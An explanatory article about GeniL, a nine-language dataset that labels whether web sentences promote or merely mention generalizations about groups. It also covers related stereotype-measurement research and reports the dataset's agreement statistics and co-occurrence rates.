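# Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and GeniL, a multilingual dataset of generalizations about groups

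## Why stereotype tests needed to look at whole sentences

GeniL, short for Generalization in Language, is a dataset of about 50,000 sentences from the web in nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Malay, Portuguese and Spanish. Human annotators marked whether each sentence generalizes about a group of people. Five researchers at Google Research created it: Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Sagar Gubbi Venkatesh, Sunipa Dev, Shachi Dave and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran. They posted their paper as a preprint in April 2024, revised it in August and presented it that year at the first Conference on Language Modeling (COLM). They wanted a better way to detect whether a text, especially one written by a language model, spreads stereotypes.

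The paper opens with three sentences about the French. "As French they must be rude" promotes a generalization, because the writer infers rudeness from nationality. "People think the French are very rude" mentions the same generalization but leaves open whether the writer shares it. "My French friends think I am rude" does neither, because "rude" describes the writer and "French" describes the friends. All three contain "French" and "rude", and the usual tests for stereotypes could not tell them apart.

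Prabhakaran is the last of the five authors, and the paper marks him and Dave as equal contributors. According to his Google Research staff page, *Vinodkumar Prabhakaran*, he earned a doctorate in computer science from Columbia University in 2015 and did postdoctoral work at Stanford. The page describes his research as a mix of language processing and social science, on subjects that include racial disparities in policing and abusive behaviour online.

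An identity term is a word that names a group of people, such as "French". An attribute is a word for a trait or behaviour that someone may ascribe to a group, such as "rude". An association is a pair of one identity term and one attribute, written (French, rude). A co-occurrence is the appearance of both words in one sentence, whatever the sentence means. A generalization is a statement suggesting that an attribute applies to the members of a group as a whole. A stereotype is a simplified belief about a group that is known to circulate in a society.

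A generalization need not be a stereotype. Someone who writes that Norwegians cannot park a car is generalizing about Norwegians, even if nobody else has ever thought so. (French, rude) is a familiar stereotype, but the sentence about the French friends contains both words without generalizing about the French. Association is a broader category. In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) give the example of women, whom text may associate with both breast cancer and nursing, though only the link with nursing is a common stereotype.

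### Templates and sentence pairs

One older kind of test puts words into a fixed sentence template. Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, built theirs on natural language inference, a task in which a program estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Their example pairs "The rude person visited the bishop" with "The Uzbekistani person visited the bishop". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the right answer is neutral. The model they tried gave a probability of 0.842 that the first implied the second.

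The researchers then generated such pairs in bulk. With 26 evaluative words such as "evil", 27 verbs, 95 objects and 32 nationalities, one sentence form yields 26 × 27 × 95 × 32 = 2,134,080 pairs. If *n<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model assigns to "neutral" for pair *i*, and there are *M* pairs, one of their scores is the average

(1/*M*) Σ *n<sub>i</sub>*

which an unbiased model would bring to 1. A model using GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, scored 0.713 on nationalities, and for roughly a quarter of the pairs it preferred an answer other than neutral.

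This is decent evidence that a model links certain words, but weaker evidence about stereotypes, because the procedure combines every evaluative word with every nationality, whether or not anyone believes the combination. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that model error could explain the bishop example. Jha and colleagues later fixed part of this problem by filling the template with pairs that people had recognized as stereotypes, such as (Italian, seductive), but they kept the same kind of sentence. "An Italian person bought a coat" describes one shopper, not Italians in general, so the test cannot show whether a model would write a stereotyping sentence of its own.

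The results also depend heavily on wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded templates from earlier studies while keeping their meaning roughly constant. In one test, they measured the share of positive traits that a model linked more strongly to male words than to female ones. The share was about 22% with templates like "he is kind", 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% when "can be described as" replaced it.

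Other tests replace the template with sentences that people wrote for the purpose. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) covers gender, profession, race and religion in English. Each item has a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated version, and the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The unrelated version checks whether the model handles language sensibly at all. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) still calls the dataset foundational. Nikita Nangia and colleagues controlled the contrast more strictly in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), where the sentences in each of 1,508 pairs about stereotypes in the United States differ only in the words naming the group. Crowdworkers wrote the pairs, and five others checked each one.

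People wrote the sentences in *CrowS-Pairs*, so they vary more than sentences made from a template, but they are still short and stand alone. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) identifies this as a limit on what the dataset can reveal about context. The test also shows only which of two prewritten sentences a model rates as more likely, so it can't judge whether a new sentence, written by a model or a person, expresses a stereotype.

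Such tests remain common. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, described the comparison of two sentence probabilities as a prominent method in recent work, and showed that it can contradict itself. They took the stereotype that boys are good at maths and asked how readily the model Llama-3.1-8B continues "Boys" and "Girls" with "are good at math". The measure is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), where a number closer to zero means a likelier continuation. Subtracting the girls' figure from the boys' gives

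−3.15 − (−2.82) = −0.33

so the model appears to favour girls as good at maths. With "bad at math" in place of "good at math", the same subtraction gives

−3.26 − (−2.78) = −0.48

and the model appears to favour girls as bad at maths too. Across nine models and four languages, between 17% and 30% of the stereotypes produced contradictions of this kind.

To correct for this, they test both the attribute and its opposite, and subtract one result from the other. Here that leaves −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15, a slight lean towards the original stereotype, because the general preference for "Girls" cancels out. This is a real improvement, but the results still depend somewhat on phrasing. When the researchers ranked stereotypes by strength using two random halves of their paraphrases, the rankings correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.7. Every test sentence must also name a group and then an attribute.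 Stepanova and colleagues cite GeniL for the point that people often express stereotypes as generalizing statements, and use that point to build better test sentences, whereas GeniL used it to study the meaning of sentences already in circulation.

### Counting words that appear together

Co-occurrence counts use existing text, measuring how often the two words of an association appear in the same sentence. Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, with Prabhakaran as last author, applied this method to India in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022). They listed pairs such as (Bihari, labourer) and asked Indian annotators whether each was a stereotype widely held in society. Then they searched English Wikipedia and a collection of 54 million sentences from Indian news and magazines. On average, the words in a pair appeared together more often when more annotators had called the pair a stereotype.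 The researchers concluded that both collections favour stereotypical associations.

The trend suggests that the counts carry some information, but it is harder to say what. (Christian, missionary) and (Punjabi, farmer) are on the list, and newspapers have ordinary reasons to print those words together. A report about a particular Punjabi farmer adds one to the count, and so does a claim that all Punjabis are farmers. The counts would still rank pairs correctly if the share of generalizing sentences were the same for every pair, but if it differs between pairs or languages, even the ranking can mislead. GeniL found that the share is usually low and that it varies.

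Bhatt and colleagues also probed models directly with templates such as "Biharis are most likely to work as", and checked whether the stereotypical word was among the model's five most likely completions. This template has the opposite flaw to the one about the coat. It already makes a generalization, so almost any job the model supplies will complete one, and researchers cannot tell how often the model would generalize without being prompted to.

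### The lists of stereotypes behind GeniL

Lists of associations have been a large part of Prabhakaran's work, and they reflect a view about how culture shapes AI. In *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 workshop paper, Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson argued that AI systems absorb the assumptions of the few countries where most developers work, so safety measures can fail elsewhere. A moderation system may miss a term that is offensive only in one culture. Tests for racial bias have the same weakness, because the identity terms they use often make sense only in the United States. The three researchers called for evaluations that fit the places where people use the systems.

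The Indian list was one response, but it covered only region and religion, in English. *SeeGULL*, also in English, covered more by having language models propose the pairs and people judge them. It has 7,750 associations, about 179 national groups, that at least one of three annotators recognized as stereotypes. All three recognized 1,171 of them.

*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 20 other languages, and GeniL's word pairs come from its dataset. Prabhakaran, Dave and Dev were co-authors. The team began with names for 179 nationalities, translated into each language, and added local names such as the Dutch *Drenten*, for people from Drenthe. They showed the language model PaLM 2 a few known stereotypes as pairs and had it continue the list. Three annotators who lived in the relevant country then marked each of the 35,131 proposed pairs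 as a stereotype, not a stereotype, or unsure. The published dataset keeps the 25,861 pairs that received at least one vote for "stereotype", along with the number of votes, so that users can set a stricter threshold.

Annotators in Portugal and Brazil judged the same 1,138 pairs in Portuguese very differently. At least two of the three annotators in Portugal recognized 45% of the pairs as stereotypes, compared with about 75% in Brazil. A single list for the language would have hidden this difference.

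The offensiveness ratings are cruder because they don't account for which group a word describes or how a sentence uses it. Three annotators rated each attribute from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive), and Bhutani and colleagues assigned the average to every pair containing that attribute. Jha and colleagues had already pointed out that calling Asians hardworking is not offensive by itself, but becomes a problem when someone uses it to rank Asians against other groups. They acknowledged that their dataset does not capture such context.

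Researchers have continued to work on the lists since GeniL. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026), again including Prabhakaran and Dev, interviewed 410 people by telephone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They gathered 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 languages of the region, and the participants rated how offensive and how common each one was. This list is better because no language model decides what goes on it, but the researchers still tested six recent models against it by translating the inference templates from 2019. Gemini 3 Pro endorsed the Kenyan stereotypes 36% of the time in English and 39% in Swahili, the highest rates in the study. Those rates describe inferences between template sentences, so they have the same limits as earlier template tests.

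Suppose a developer uses one of these lists as a filter and blocks any output that contains both words of a listed pair. With (French, rude) on the list, the filter blocks all three sentences about the French, including the one that doesn't generalize about French people. It lets through the remark about Norwegian parking because no annotator recognized that pair as a stereotype. A stricter vote threshold would change which pairs are on the list but would not help with either mistake. The list records what people in a society are known to believe, but a filter also has to account for what the sentence claims.

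This division of labour in GeniL developed gradually. An earlier abstract on the Google Research page describes how the team tried to have people from several regions detect stereotypes in text, and repeatedly revised the definition of the task until it became detecting "generalizing language". This is easier for annotators because they can usually judge from the sentence itself whether it makes a broad claim about a group, but they may not know whether a belief is widespread, which depends on the society.

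## How annotators told promoting a generalization from mentioning one

For *GeniL*, Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) assigned three annotators to each sentence. The annotators saw the sentence without the identity term or attribute highlighted, and first decided whether it contained a generalization about any group of people. Under the manual, a generalization could be positive or negative, accurate or inaccurate. Annotators who found one highlighted the words naming the group and the attribute, keeping the attribute to a single word if possible. They then decided whether the sentence promoted the generalization or only mentioned it.

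Annotators had two further options for doubtful cases. "Other" was for a sentence that clearly contained a generalization but fit neither label. "Can't decide" was for a sentence too vague to tell whether it contained one, and the manual asked annotators to explain that choice in writing.

A sentence counts as generalizing if at least two of the three annotators said so. Davani and colleagues do not explain how they then chose its type, such as promoting or mentioning. If one annotator chose promoting, another chose mentioning and the third saw no generalization, the sentence would count as generalizing, but its type would be tied. In the published counts, nearly all generalizing sentences are labeled promoting or mentioning, so very few can have been labeled "other".

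Annotators looked for any generalization in a sentence, so the one they found could differ from the association that had brought the sentence into the dataset. One Portuguese example describes Colombians as much more open and extroverted than Europeans or North Americans. Its listed association is (*norte*, *extrovertido*), where *norte* is a piece of *norte-americano*, but the sentence is mainly about Colombians.

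### Whether the writer seems to believe it

Annotators labeled a sentence as promoting a generalization if it suggested that its author believed the generalization. They labeled it as mentioning the generalization if the author was quoting or reporting someone else and did not necessarily agree.

In one of the manual's examples, the writer says that poverty is spreading in Laos "despite the people of Laos' hardworking perseverance". This counts as promoting, even though the sentence is mainly about poverty, because the writer takes it for granted that Laotians are hardworking. In another example, the writer promises "those who think the Irish are a hard-drinking but jolly race" that a play will open their eyes. This counts as mentioning because the writer attributes the belief to other people and seems to reject it.

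Two sentences about Turks show that praise can get either label. "Travelers will find Turks to be exceptionally gracious hosts" is labeled promoting. A report that Representative Maritza Davila called Turks the most diligent of New York's ethnic communities is labeled mentioning, because it attributes the opinion to her. The reporter may well agree with her, but the sentence doesn't show it. Mentioning therefore covers writers who reject a generalization, are neutral about it, or agree with it but don't say so.

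The manual also includes a sentence that recommends visiting a wrestler, "Randall Lovikiv, the hard drinking Russian". This is not generalizing, because it describes one man. A reader might suspect that the writer mentioned his nationality because of a stereotype about Russians, but annotators were to judge what the sentence claims about the group.

Davani and colleagues trace the two labels to the linguist Michael Halliday, who in 1973 distinguished using language to express ideas from using it to influence people. They match mentioning with expressing and promoting with influencing. The match is loose, since most sentences do both, and the manual's test is about belief, not influence. The writer of the sentence about Laos seems to believe that Laotians are hardworking but doesn't seem to be trying to persuade anyone of it. The belief test is more practical because a single sentence is usually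 better evidence of its writer's beliefs than of their aims.

The manual's test also works on some tricky wording. The Spanish sentence "Los rusos beben mucho vodka, no es un mito" ("Russians drink a lot of vodka, it's not a myth") refers to a common belief and contains a negation, but it is promoting because the writer vouches for the belief. Other labels are harder to defend. One French example, labeled mentioning, says that fishing is the main source of food and income for many small communities in the Seychelles. The writer states this as a fact and attributes it to nobody, so by the manual's test it should be promoting, if it is a generalization about people at all.

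### Generalizations that allow exceptions

The paper's definition of a generalization, taken literally, covers only claims about "all members" of a group. Few of the examples are that sweeping. A guidebook writer who calls Turks gracious hosts is not denying that some are rude to guests.

Linguists call such sentences generics. A generic ascribes a property to a kind without a word like "all" or "most", and it can hold despite exceptions. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Ravens are black", which people accept even though albino ravens exist. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) cites earlier psychological work and assumes that stereotypes normally take this form, but cautions that native speakers might sometimes express the same stereotype with "all" or "most".

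How common a property is does not settle whether people accept a generic. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, refitted a formula to ratings that Ryu and colleagues had collected from people in 2022. For statements that ascribe a property to a kind, it is

*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*

*A* is how acceptable people find the statement, from −3 to 3. *P* is how likely they think a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100. *C* is how strongly the property distinguishes that kind from related ones, from −3 to 3. When *P* is only 10, the formula gives −2.47, a clear rejection, for a property that is not distinctive (*C* = −1), but 0.71, a slight acceptance, for one that is (*C* = 2). This is why "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true although few mosquitoes do. Conversely, people reject "Canadians are right-handed", although most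 Canadians are.

Most of the test statements were about animals and objects, but if the pattern carries over to national groups, someone could accept "Russians are hard-drinking" because heavy drinking seems typically Russian, without believing that most Russians drink heavily. An annotator who literally applied a definition requiring "all members" would miss that sentence and label very little as generalizing.

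However, "all members" may describe what some readers take away from a generic, even if it overstates what the writer said. According to research that Abassy and colleagues review, people who accept a generic such as "Ducks lay eggs" often also accept "All ducks lay eggs", which is false because male ducks do not. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Augmentation for Mitigating Generic Overgeneralization in Multilingual Language Models* (Ralethe and Buys, 2025) reports a similar error by language models in English and four South African languages.

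### Use, mention and belief

GeniL's labels resemble the distinction philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to harmful claims that a writer attributes to someone else. The paper focused on counterspeech. These replies challenge hate speech or misinformation and often have to repeat part of what they oppose, as in "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes".

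The researchers took existing pairs of a harmful statement and a reply written by a person. They asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without giving worked examples, whether each text used or mentioned harmful language. GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked only to detect hate speech or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of the replies, respectively. It wrongly flagged 16% of the replies that it had mistaken for uses, compared with 5% of those it had recognized as mentions.

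GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 12% of the replies defending Jewish people but only 1% of those defending women, which suggests that certain identity terms made it more likely to flag a reply, whatever the reply meant. A longer prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and had the model reason step by step cut the false alarm rate on replies to hate speech from 8.9% to 1.6%. The share of real hate speech that GPT-4 caught fell only slightly, from 80% to 78%.

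GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and the best models now do much better on at least some versions of the task. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) generated pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, in which one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns using it. A leading language model labelled every sentence correctly. The best of five simpler classifiers got both sentences right in 82% of pairs, and all of its mistakes were slurs it failed to flag. A perfect score on sentences built from templates is limited evidence about the messier sentences in GeniL, but it suggests that the older models' error rates were temporary.

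The comparison with philosophy is imperfect. In "People think the French are very rude", the words "French" and "rude" have their ordinary meanings, and the writer is talking about French people as well as about what others think of them, but does not endorse the claim as a whole. This is closer to "committed belief", a subject on which Prabhakaran had published since 2010, in which a program estimates whether a writer is committed to the truth of a statement. Someone who writes "The French are rude" is committed to that claim, while someone who writes "People think the French are rude" is not. The test in Davani and colleagues' manual is almost the same, though they do not draw the connection.

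Gligorić and colleagues discuss the earlier work on committed belief but keep it separate from use and mention. Hateful language is often indirect and may take the form of a question, so a writer can use it without committing to any statement. GeniL's test allows for some of these cases, because a sentence can suggest that its author believes a generalization without stating it. For example, someone who asks why the French are so rude evidently thinks they are, even without asserting it.

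A later dataset, *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025), records the form of a stereotype instead. It contains 304 stereotypes in 16 languages and 443 contrasting statements, each labelled with a "statement type". There are 651 declarations, such as "Boys should play with cars", 48 conversational remarks and 29 descriptions, plus a few sayings in each language. The descriptions are closest to GeniL's mentions. For example, "Thinness is regarded as a beauty standard" reports a norm without endorsing it. But statement type was not designed to capture belief. One conversational remark tells a girl that she can't jump because she is a girl, which GeniL's annotators would presumably call promoting. With so few descriptions, *SHADES* would also be a poor source of examples for training a classifier to recognize mentions.

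### Should a filter let mentions through?

Davani and colleagues argue that the distinction matters for filtering. They suggest that people selecting training data may have to deal with both sentences that promote a generalization and those that only mention one, perhaps in different ways, while people checking a model's outputs can arguably leave the mentions alone.

They say little about why training data should be different. One possible reason is that a model learns from a sentence's wording regardless of the writer's framing, so even "People think the French are very rude" trains it to follow "French" with "rude". Research on negation offers some indirect support. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they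 did without the "not". The researchers found that models handle negation by suppressing the original answer, sometimes too weakly. Their experiments did not involve stereotypes, but they make it plausible that a model can keep an association even when a sentence denies it.

For outputs, the main objection comes from psychology. People tend to deny things that someone might have expected, so "the train was not late this morning" suggests that the train is often late. *The Negation Bias* (Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus, 2010) applied this to stereotypes. In one experiment, participants rated "He is not smart" as a more suitable description of a professor who had scored low on an IQ test than of a garbage man who had. In another, participants wrote descriptions of a man or a woman who played rugby or did jazz ballet, and used more negations when the sport did not match the gender stereotype.

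Another experiment in the same paper found that when a description contained a negation, readers were more likely to see the behaviour as an exception caused by circumstances rather than character. A well-meant "he is not stupid" can therefore leave the stereotype intact by presenting the person as an exception to it. Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues (2019), in *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance*, repeated the professor experiment with new materials and 693 participants in English, Dutch, Hungarian, Finnish and Serbian, and found the bias in all five languages. They did not repeat the experiment on readers, so the evidence for how people choose their words is stronger than the evidence for how those words affect readers.

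These experiments used descriptions of individuals, which weakens the objection. GeniL's annotators would label "He is not smart" as not generalizing, for the same reason as the sentence about the Russian wrestler. The findings are better evidence that a sentence can convey a stereotype without fitting either of GeniL's generalizing labels than that mentioning a generalization does harm. Applying them to "The French are not rude" is a reasonable extrapolation. Even researchers who accept the effect have trouble building it into a detector. Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, acknowledge that negation can convey a stereotype, but leave it out of their list of warning signs to keep the judgments more objective.

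Gligorić and colleagues warn that writers can use mentioned language to disguise what they mean, and that a rule protecting counterspeech might also protect harmful posts written in the same form. If a model's filter passed anything that began with "some people say", users would soon learn to ask the model to start with that phrase.

A model that is blocked from ever mentioning a stereotype cannot explain where it came from, report that a politician voiced it, or help someone answer it. Careful wording can also reduce the risk of mentioning one. For example, the reply about medieval stereotypes explains where the charge came from and adds that it has nothing to do with how Jewish people actually handle money.

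On balance, letting mentions through is a sensible default for outputs, but GeniL's label for mentions is too broad to be the whole rule. It covers both the sentence about the Irish play and Davila's remark about Turks. It also covers another of the manual's examples, in which a woman denies one generalization by saying that Namibians "in general, are not lazy" but makes another by saying that they rely too much on the government. To treat these sentences differently, a filter would have to detect whether the writer was rejecting the belief, explaining it or just passing it on.

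Knowing who holds the belief would also help. Annotators highlighted the group and the attribute, but not who held the belief. Prabhakaran and two of his GeniL co-authors took up this question in a later paper, *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a stereotype in terms of the target group, the attribute, the association between them, the "perceiver" who holds the belief, and the context, including time and place. It cites GeniL for the point that the harm in a generalization depends partly on whether someone is mentioning or promoting it.

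The perceiver in this framework is a section of society, such as Democrats or Republicans in the United States, rather than an individual speaker like Davila. Context matters because a group's standing varies by place. Christians are a minority in India and may be marginalized there, but not in the United States. The framework is a plan for organizing data, and its creators tried it on about 20 examples from each of five existing datasets. GeniL was not one of them, so they have not yet shown how GeniL's two labels would work with the new categories.

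### How far the annotators agreed

The usefulness of any of these labels depends on whether different people would assign them in the same way. Davani and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among annotators with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*P* − *P<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *P<sub>e</sub>*)

*P* is the observed share of annotator pairs that agree, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

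| Language | Annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 3 | 0.71 |
| Spanish | 5 | 0.63 |
| Malay | 6 | 0.62 |
| Portuguese | 11 | 0.58 |
| French | 7 | 0.56 |
| Indonesian | 4 | 0.48 |
| Bengali | 8 | 0.46 |
| Arabic | 7 | 0.44 |

The correction for chance matters here because generalizations are rare. Suppose annotators answer "generalizing" 5% of the time and "not generalizing" otherwise. Two people answering at random at those rates would agree in 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of cases. A kappa of 0.44 then corresponds to about 94.7% agreement, and a kappa of 0.87 to about 98.8%. With three annotators per sentence, the annotators would disagree on about 8% of sentences at the lower kappa and 2% at the higher one. At the lower kappa, the disputed sentences would outnumber those that a majority calls generalizing.

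Davani and colleagues report one kappa for each language but do not specify whether it measures agreement only on whether a sentence generalizes or also on whether it promotes or mentions the generalization. Annotators could agree well on the first question and still disagree about whether the writer believes the generalization, and readers could not tell this from a single kappa.

The English result is the best in the table, but while the paper's introduction describes the annotators as native speakers of each language, its methods section makes an exception for English. The team recruited those annotators in India and selected them for proficiency. Their high agreement suggests that they labeled consistently, but people with similar backgrounds can also make the same mistakes. They might all miss an ironic tone or an idiom that a reader in London or Chicago would recognize as a sign that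 the writer did not mean what the sentence said, and irony helps distinguish mentioning a generalization from promoting it. The Arabic annotators were from Saudi Arabia, the Spanish ones from Mexico and the Portuguese ones from Brazil, so their labels also do not show how readers elsewhere would have judged the same sentences.

The team tried to reduce misunderstandings by testing annotators on 50 items and revising the manual wherever the same confusion kept coming up. Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect manual, since readers can differ about what a writer believes. Davani and Prabhakaran had argued in earlier work that a majority vote can hide such differences, and the GeniL team promised to release the individual annotations as well as the majority labels. With the individual annotations, a researcher could separate sentences on which all three annotators agreed from those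 decided two to one, and check whether the split votes cluster around particular annotators, groups or kinds of sentence.

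## How often group and trait words in web text form a generalization

Davani and colleagues took associations between groups and traits from SeeGULL Multilingual and searched mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, for sentences containing both words in each pair. They kept at most 15 sentences per pair to make the collection more varied, and found sentences for 8,761 pairs, with an average of about six per pair. SeeGULL Multilingual does not cover English, so the English pairs presumably came from the earlier, English-only SeeGULL.

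For Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali, SeeGULL Multilingual has separate votes from two countries. The GeniL team used only the votes from Mexico, Brazil and Bangladesh, respectively. The choice affects which pairs count as stereotypes, since Bhutani and colleagues' annotators in Brazil recognized many more stereotypes than those in Portugal.

### About one sentence in seventeen

Every sentence contained a group word and a trait word, but a majority of annotators judged only 5.9% of the sentences to be generalizing.

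| Language | Sentences | Generalizing (%) | Promoting (%) | Mentioning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4,941 | 8.7 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| French | 4,875 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| English | 11,422 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Malay | 4,969 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Portuguese | 4,965 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Arabic | 4,803 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Spanish | 4,965 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Indonesian | 4,905 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
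| Hindi | 4,993 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Overall, 5.9% of the sentences in which a group word and a trait word co-occur form a generalization, so counting every co-occurrence as one gives about 17 times the true number. The count is about 11 times the true number in Bengali, where 8.7% of the sentences generalize, and about 53 times in Hindi, where 1.9% do.

Dividing every count by 17 would still give wrong estimates for individual languages. For 1,000 sentences, the corrected estimate would be 59 generalizations in both Hindi and Bengali, when the true numbers are about 19 in Hindi and 87 in Bengali. A separate factor for each language would fix this only if all pairs of group and trait words within a language formed generalizations at the same rate.

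Davani and colleagues found that a group word and a trait word in the same sentence usually do not form a generalization, and that the rate differs widely between groups. A pair that appears together more often can therefore form fewer generalizations. For example, if one pair appears in 200 sentences, of which 2% generalize, and another appears in 100, of which 10% do, the first forms 4 generalizations and the second forms 10. A filter based on co-occurrence would also block more harmless sentences about some groups than about others.

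The evidence for differences between individual pairs is weaker than it looks in the paper's plots, because six sentences are too few to estimate a rate of a few percent. Even if every pair had a true rate of 5.9%, about 69% of pairs with six sentences would show no generalizations, and 26% would show exactly one, for an apparent rate of 17%. Much of the scatter could therefore be due to chance. The rates for groups are steadier, since each group's rate combines the sentences from all its pairs.

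Comparing large sets of pairs gives firmer evidence. In Portuguese, 6.0% of the 4,369 sentences containing a recognized stereotype generalize, compared with 0.8% (5 of 609) of those containing other pairs. At the 6.0% rate, about 36 of those 609 sentences would have been generalizations. The correction factor would be about 17 for the recognized stereotypes and 122 for the other pairs.

### Known stereotypes are only slightly different

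For this comparison, Davani and colleagues counted a pair as a known stereotype if at least two of the three SeeGULL annotators had recognized it. Across all languages, such pairs form a generalization in 6.5% of the sentences that contain them, compared with 4.8% for other pairs. The paper's appendix gives the counts needed to calculate the rates for each language.

| Language | Known stereotypes (%) | Other pairs (%) |
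|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| French | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| English | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Malay | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Portuguese | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Arabic | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Spanish | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Indonesian | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Hindi | 2.5 | 1.5 |

English has almost no gap, and Malay has a gap in the opposite direction. Some of the overall gap comes from the mix of languages. Hindi and Indonesian, which have the lowest rates, make up 30% of the sentences with other pairs but only 13% of those with known stereotypes. When each language has equal weight, the gap narrows, with rates of 6.0% and 4.9%.

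The appendix counts add up to 11,020 English sentences and 5,239 Malay sentences, while the paper's main table lists 11,422 and 4,969. The differences in Spanish and Portuguese are smaller. Davani and colleagues do not explain the discrepancies, but they are too small to create a large gap in English or to undo the reversal in Malay.

The comparison may also understate the difference between stereotypes and arbitrary pairs. The published SeeGULL Multilingual list leaves out pairs with no votes. If the GeniL team used that list, the "other" pairs in most languages were less familiar stereotypes that got one vote out of three.

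Even so, limiting a co-occurrence filter to pairs that are well-attested stereotypes would not make it more precise in English. It would flag about 13 sentences for every one that generalizes, the same as a filter using the other pairs.

On average, 7.8% of sentences containing the group and trait words of an offensive stereotype generalize, compared with 6.0% for known stereotypes in general. The 7.8% figure seems to be an average over languages, so 6.0% is the fair comparison. The paper describes offensive stereotypes in a caption as "extremely unlikely" to appear in generalizing language, but notes in its text that they do so more often than other stereotypes. Both descriptions are roughly right, since the rate is higher but still low.

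### How many generalizations the writers endorse

On average across languages, 63% of generalizing sentences promote the generalization, and most of the rest mention it. The share that promote it is highest in English (79%) and lowest in Arabic (45%) and Malay (48%). The Arabic and Malay figures are too close to half to establish that mentions outnumber endorsements, because they are based on only about 245 and 385 generalizing sentences. Their difference from English is much too large to be due to chance.

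English and Malay have the same generalization rate, 7.7%, but 6.0% of all the English sentences promote a generalization, compared with 3.7% of the Malay ones. A co-occurrence filter meant to stop only sentences that promote a generalization would overcount them about 17-fold in English, 27-fold in Malay, 43-fold in Arabic and 77-fold in Hindi.

Some of the variation may come from how the team combined annotators' votes. Davani and colleagues write in their notes on the released data that they count a generalizing sentence as promoting if most annotators labeled it that way. If they treated split votes as mentions, languages in which annotators disagreed more would tend to have lower promoting shares.

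### Labels that may concern other words

Annotators could mark a generalization that did not involve the matched pair, and several of the paper's examples suggest that they did. Davani and colleagues do not discuss this problem, and what follows is an interpretation of their examples.

In the clearest case, the Portuguese sentence about outgoing Colombians is listed with the pair (*norte*, *extrovertido*), which links extroversion with North Americans, although the sentence presents them as less extroverted than Colombians.

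According to the Indonesian example, bringing home gifts from a trip has become part of Indonesian culture. Its listed pair is *orang* ("person") and *budaya* ("culture"). The sentence generalizes about Indonesians, but the trait is the gift-giving custom, and *orang* could refer to a person from anywhere.

For the French sentence about fishing in the Seychelles, the pair is (*Seychelles*, *archipel*). *Archipel* ("archipelago") accurately describes the islands, not the people who live on them. Any generalization in the sentence is about the communities that depend on fishing.

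The Arabic, Bengali and Malay examples have similar problems. In the Malay sentence, for instance, the world labels Palestinians as terrorists, but the listed trait is "suffering". These examples are illustrations the team chose, so they don't show how common such mismatches are in the dataset.

Mismatches would strengthen the paper's main result. If some of the 5.9% generalize about something else, the share that generalizes about the matched pair is even lower, and 17-fold underestimates the overcounting. But mismatches would weaken the comparisons between kinds of pair, because a sentence could count as a generalizing use of an offensive stereotype due to an unrelated remark about another group. Loose pairs such as (*orang*, *budaya*) might also help explain the low Indonesian rate, since such common words appear together for many reasons.

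The team could recalculate the rates using only sentences where the words annotators highlighted match the pair the team searched for. Outside researchers may not be able to, because the columns Davani and colleagues list for the released files include the sentence, the pair and the majority labels, but not the highlighted words.

### What the sample represents

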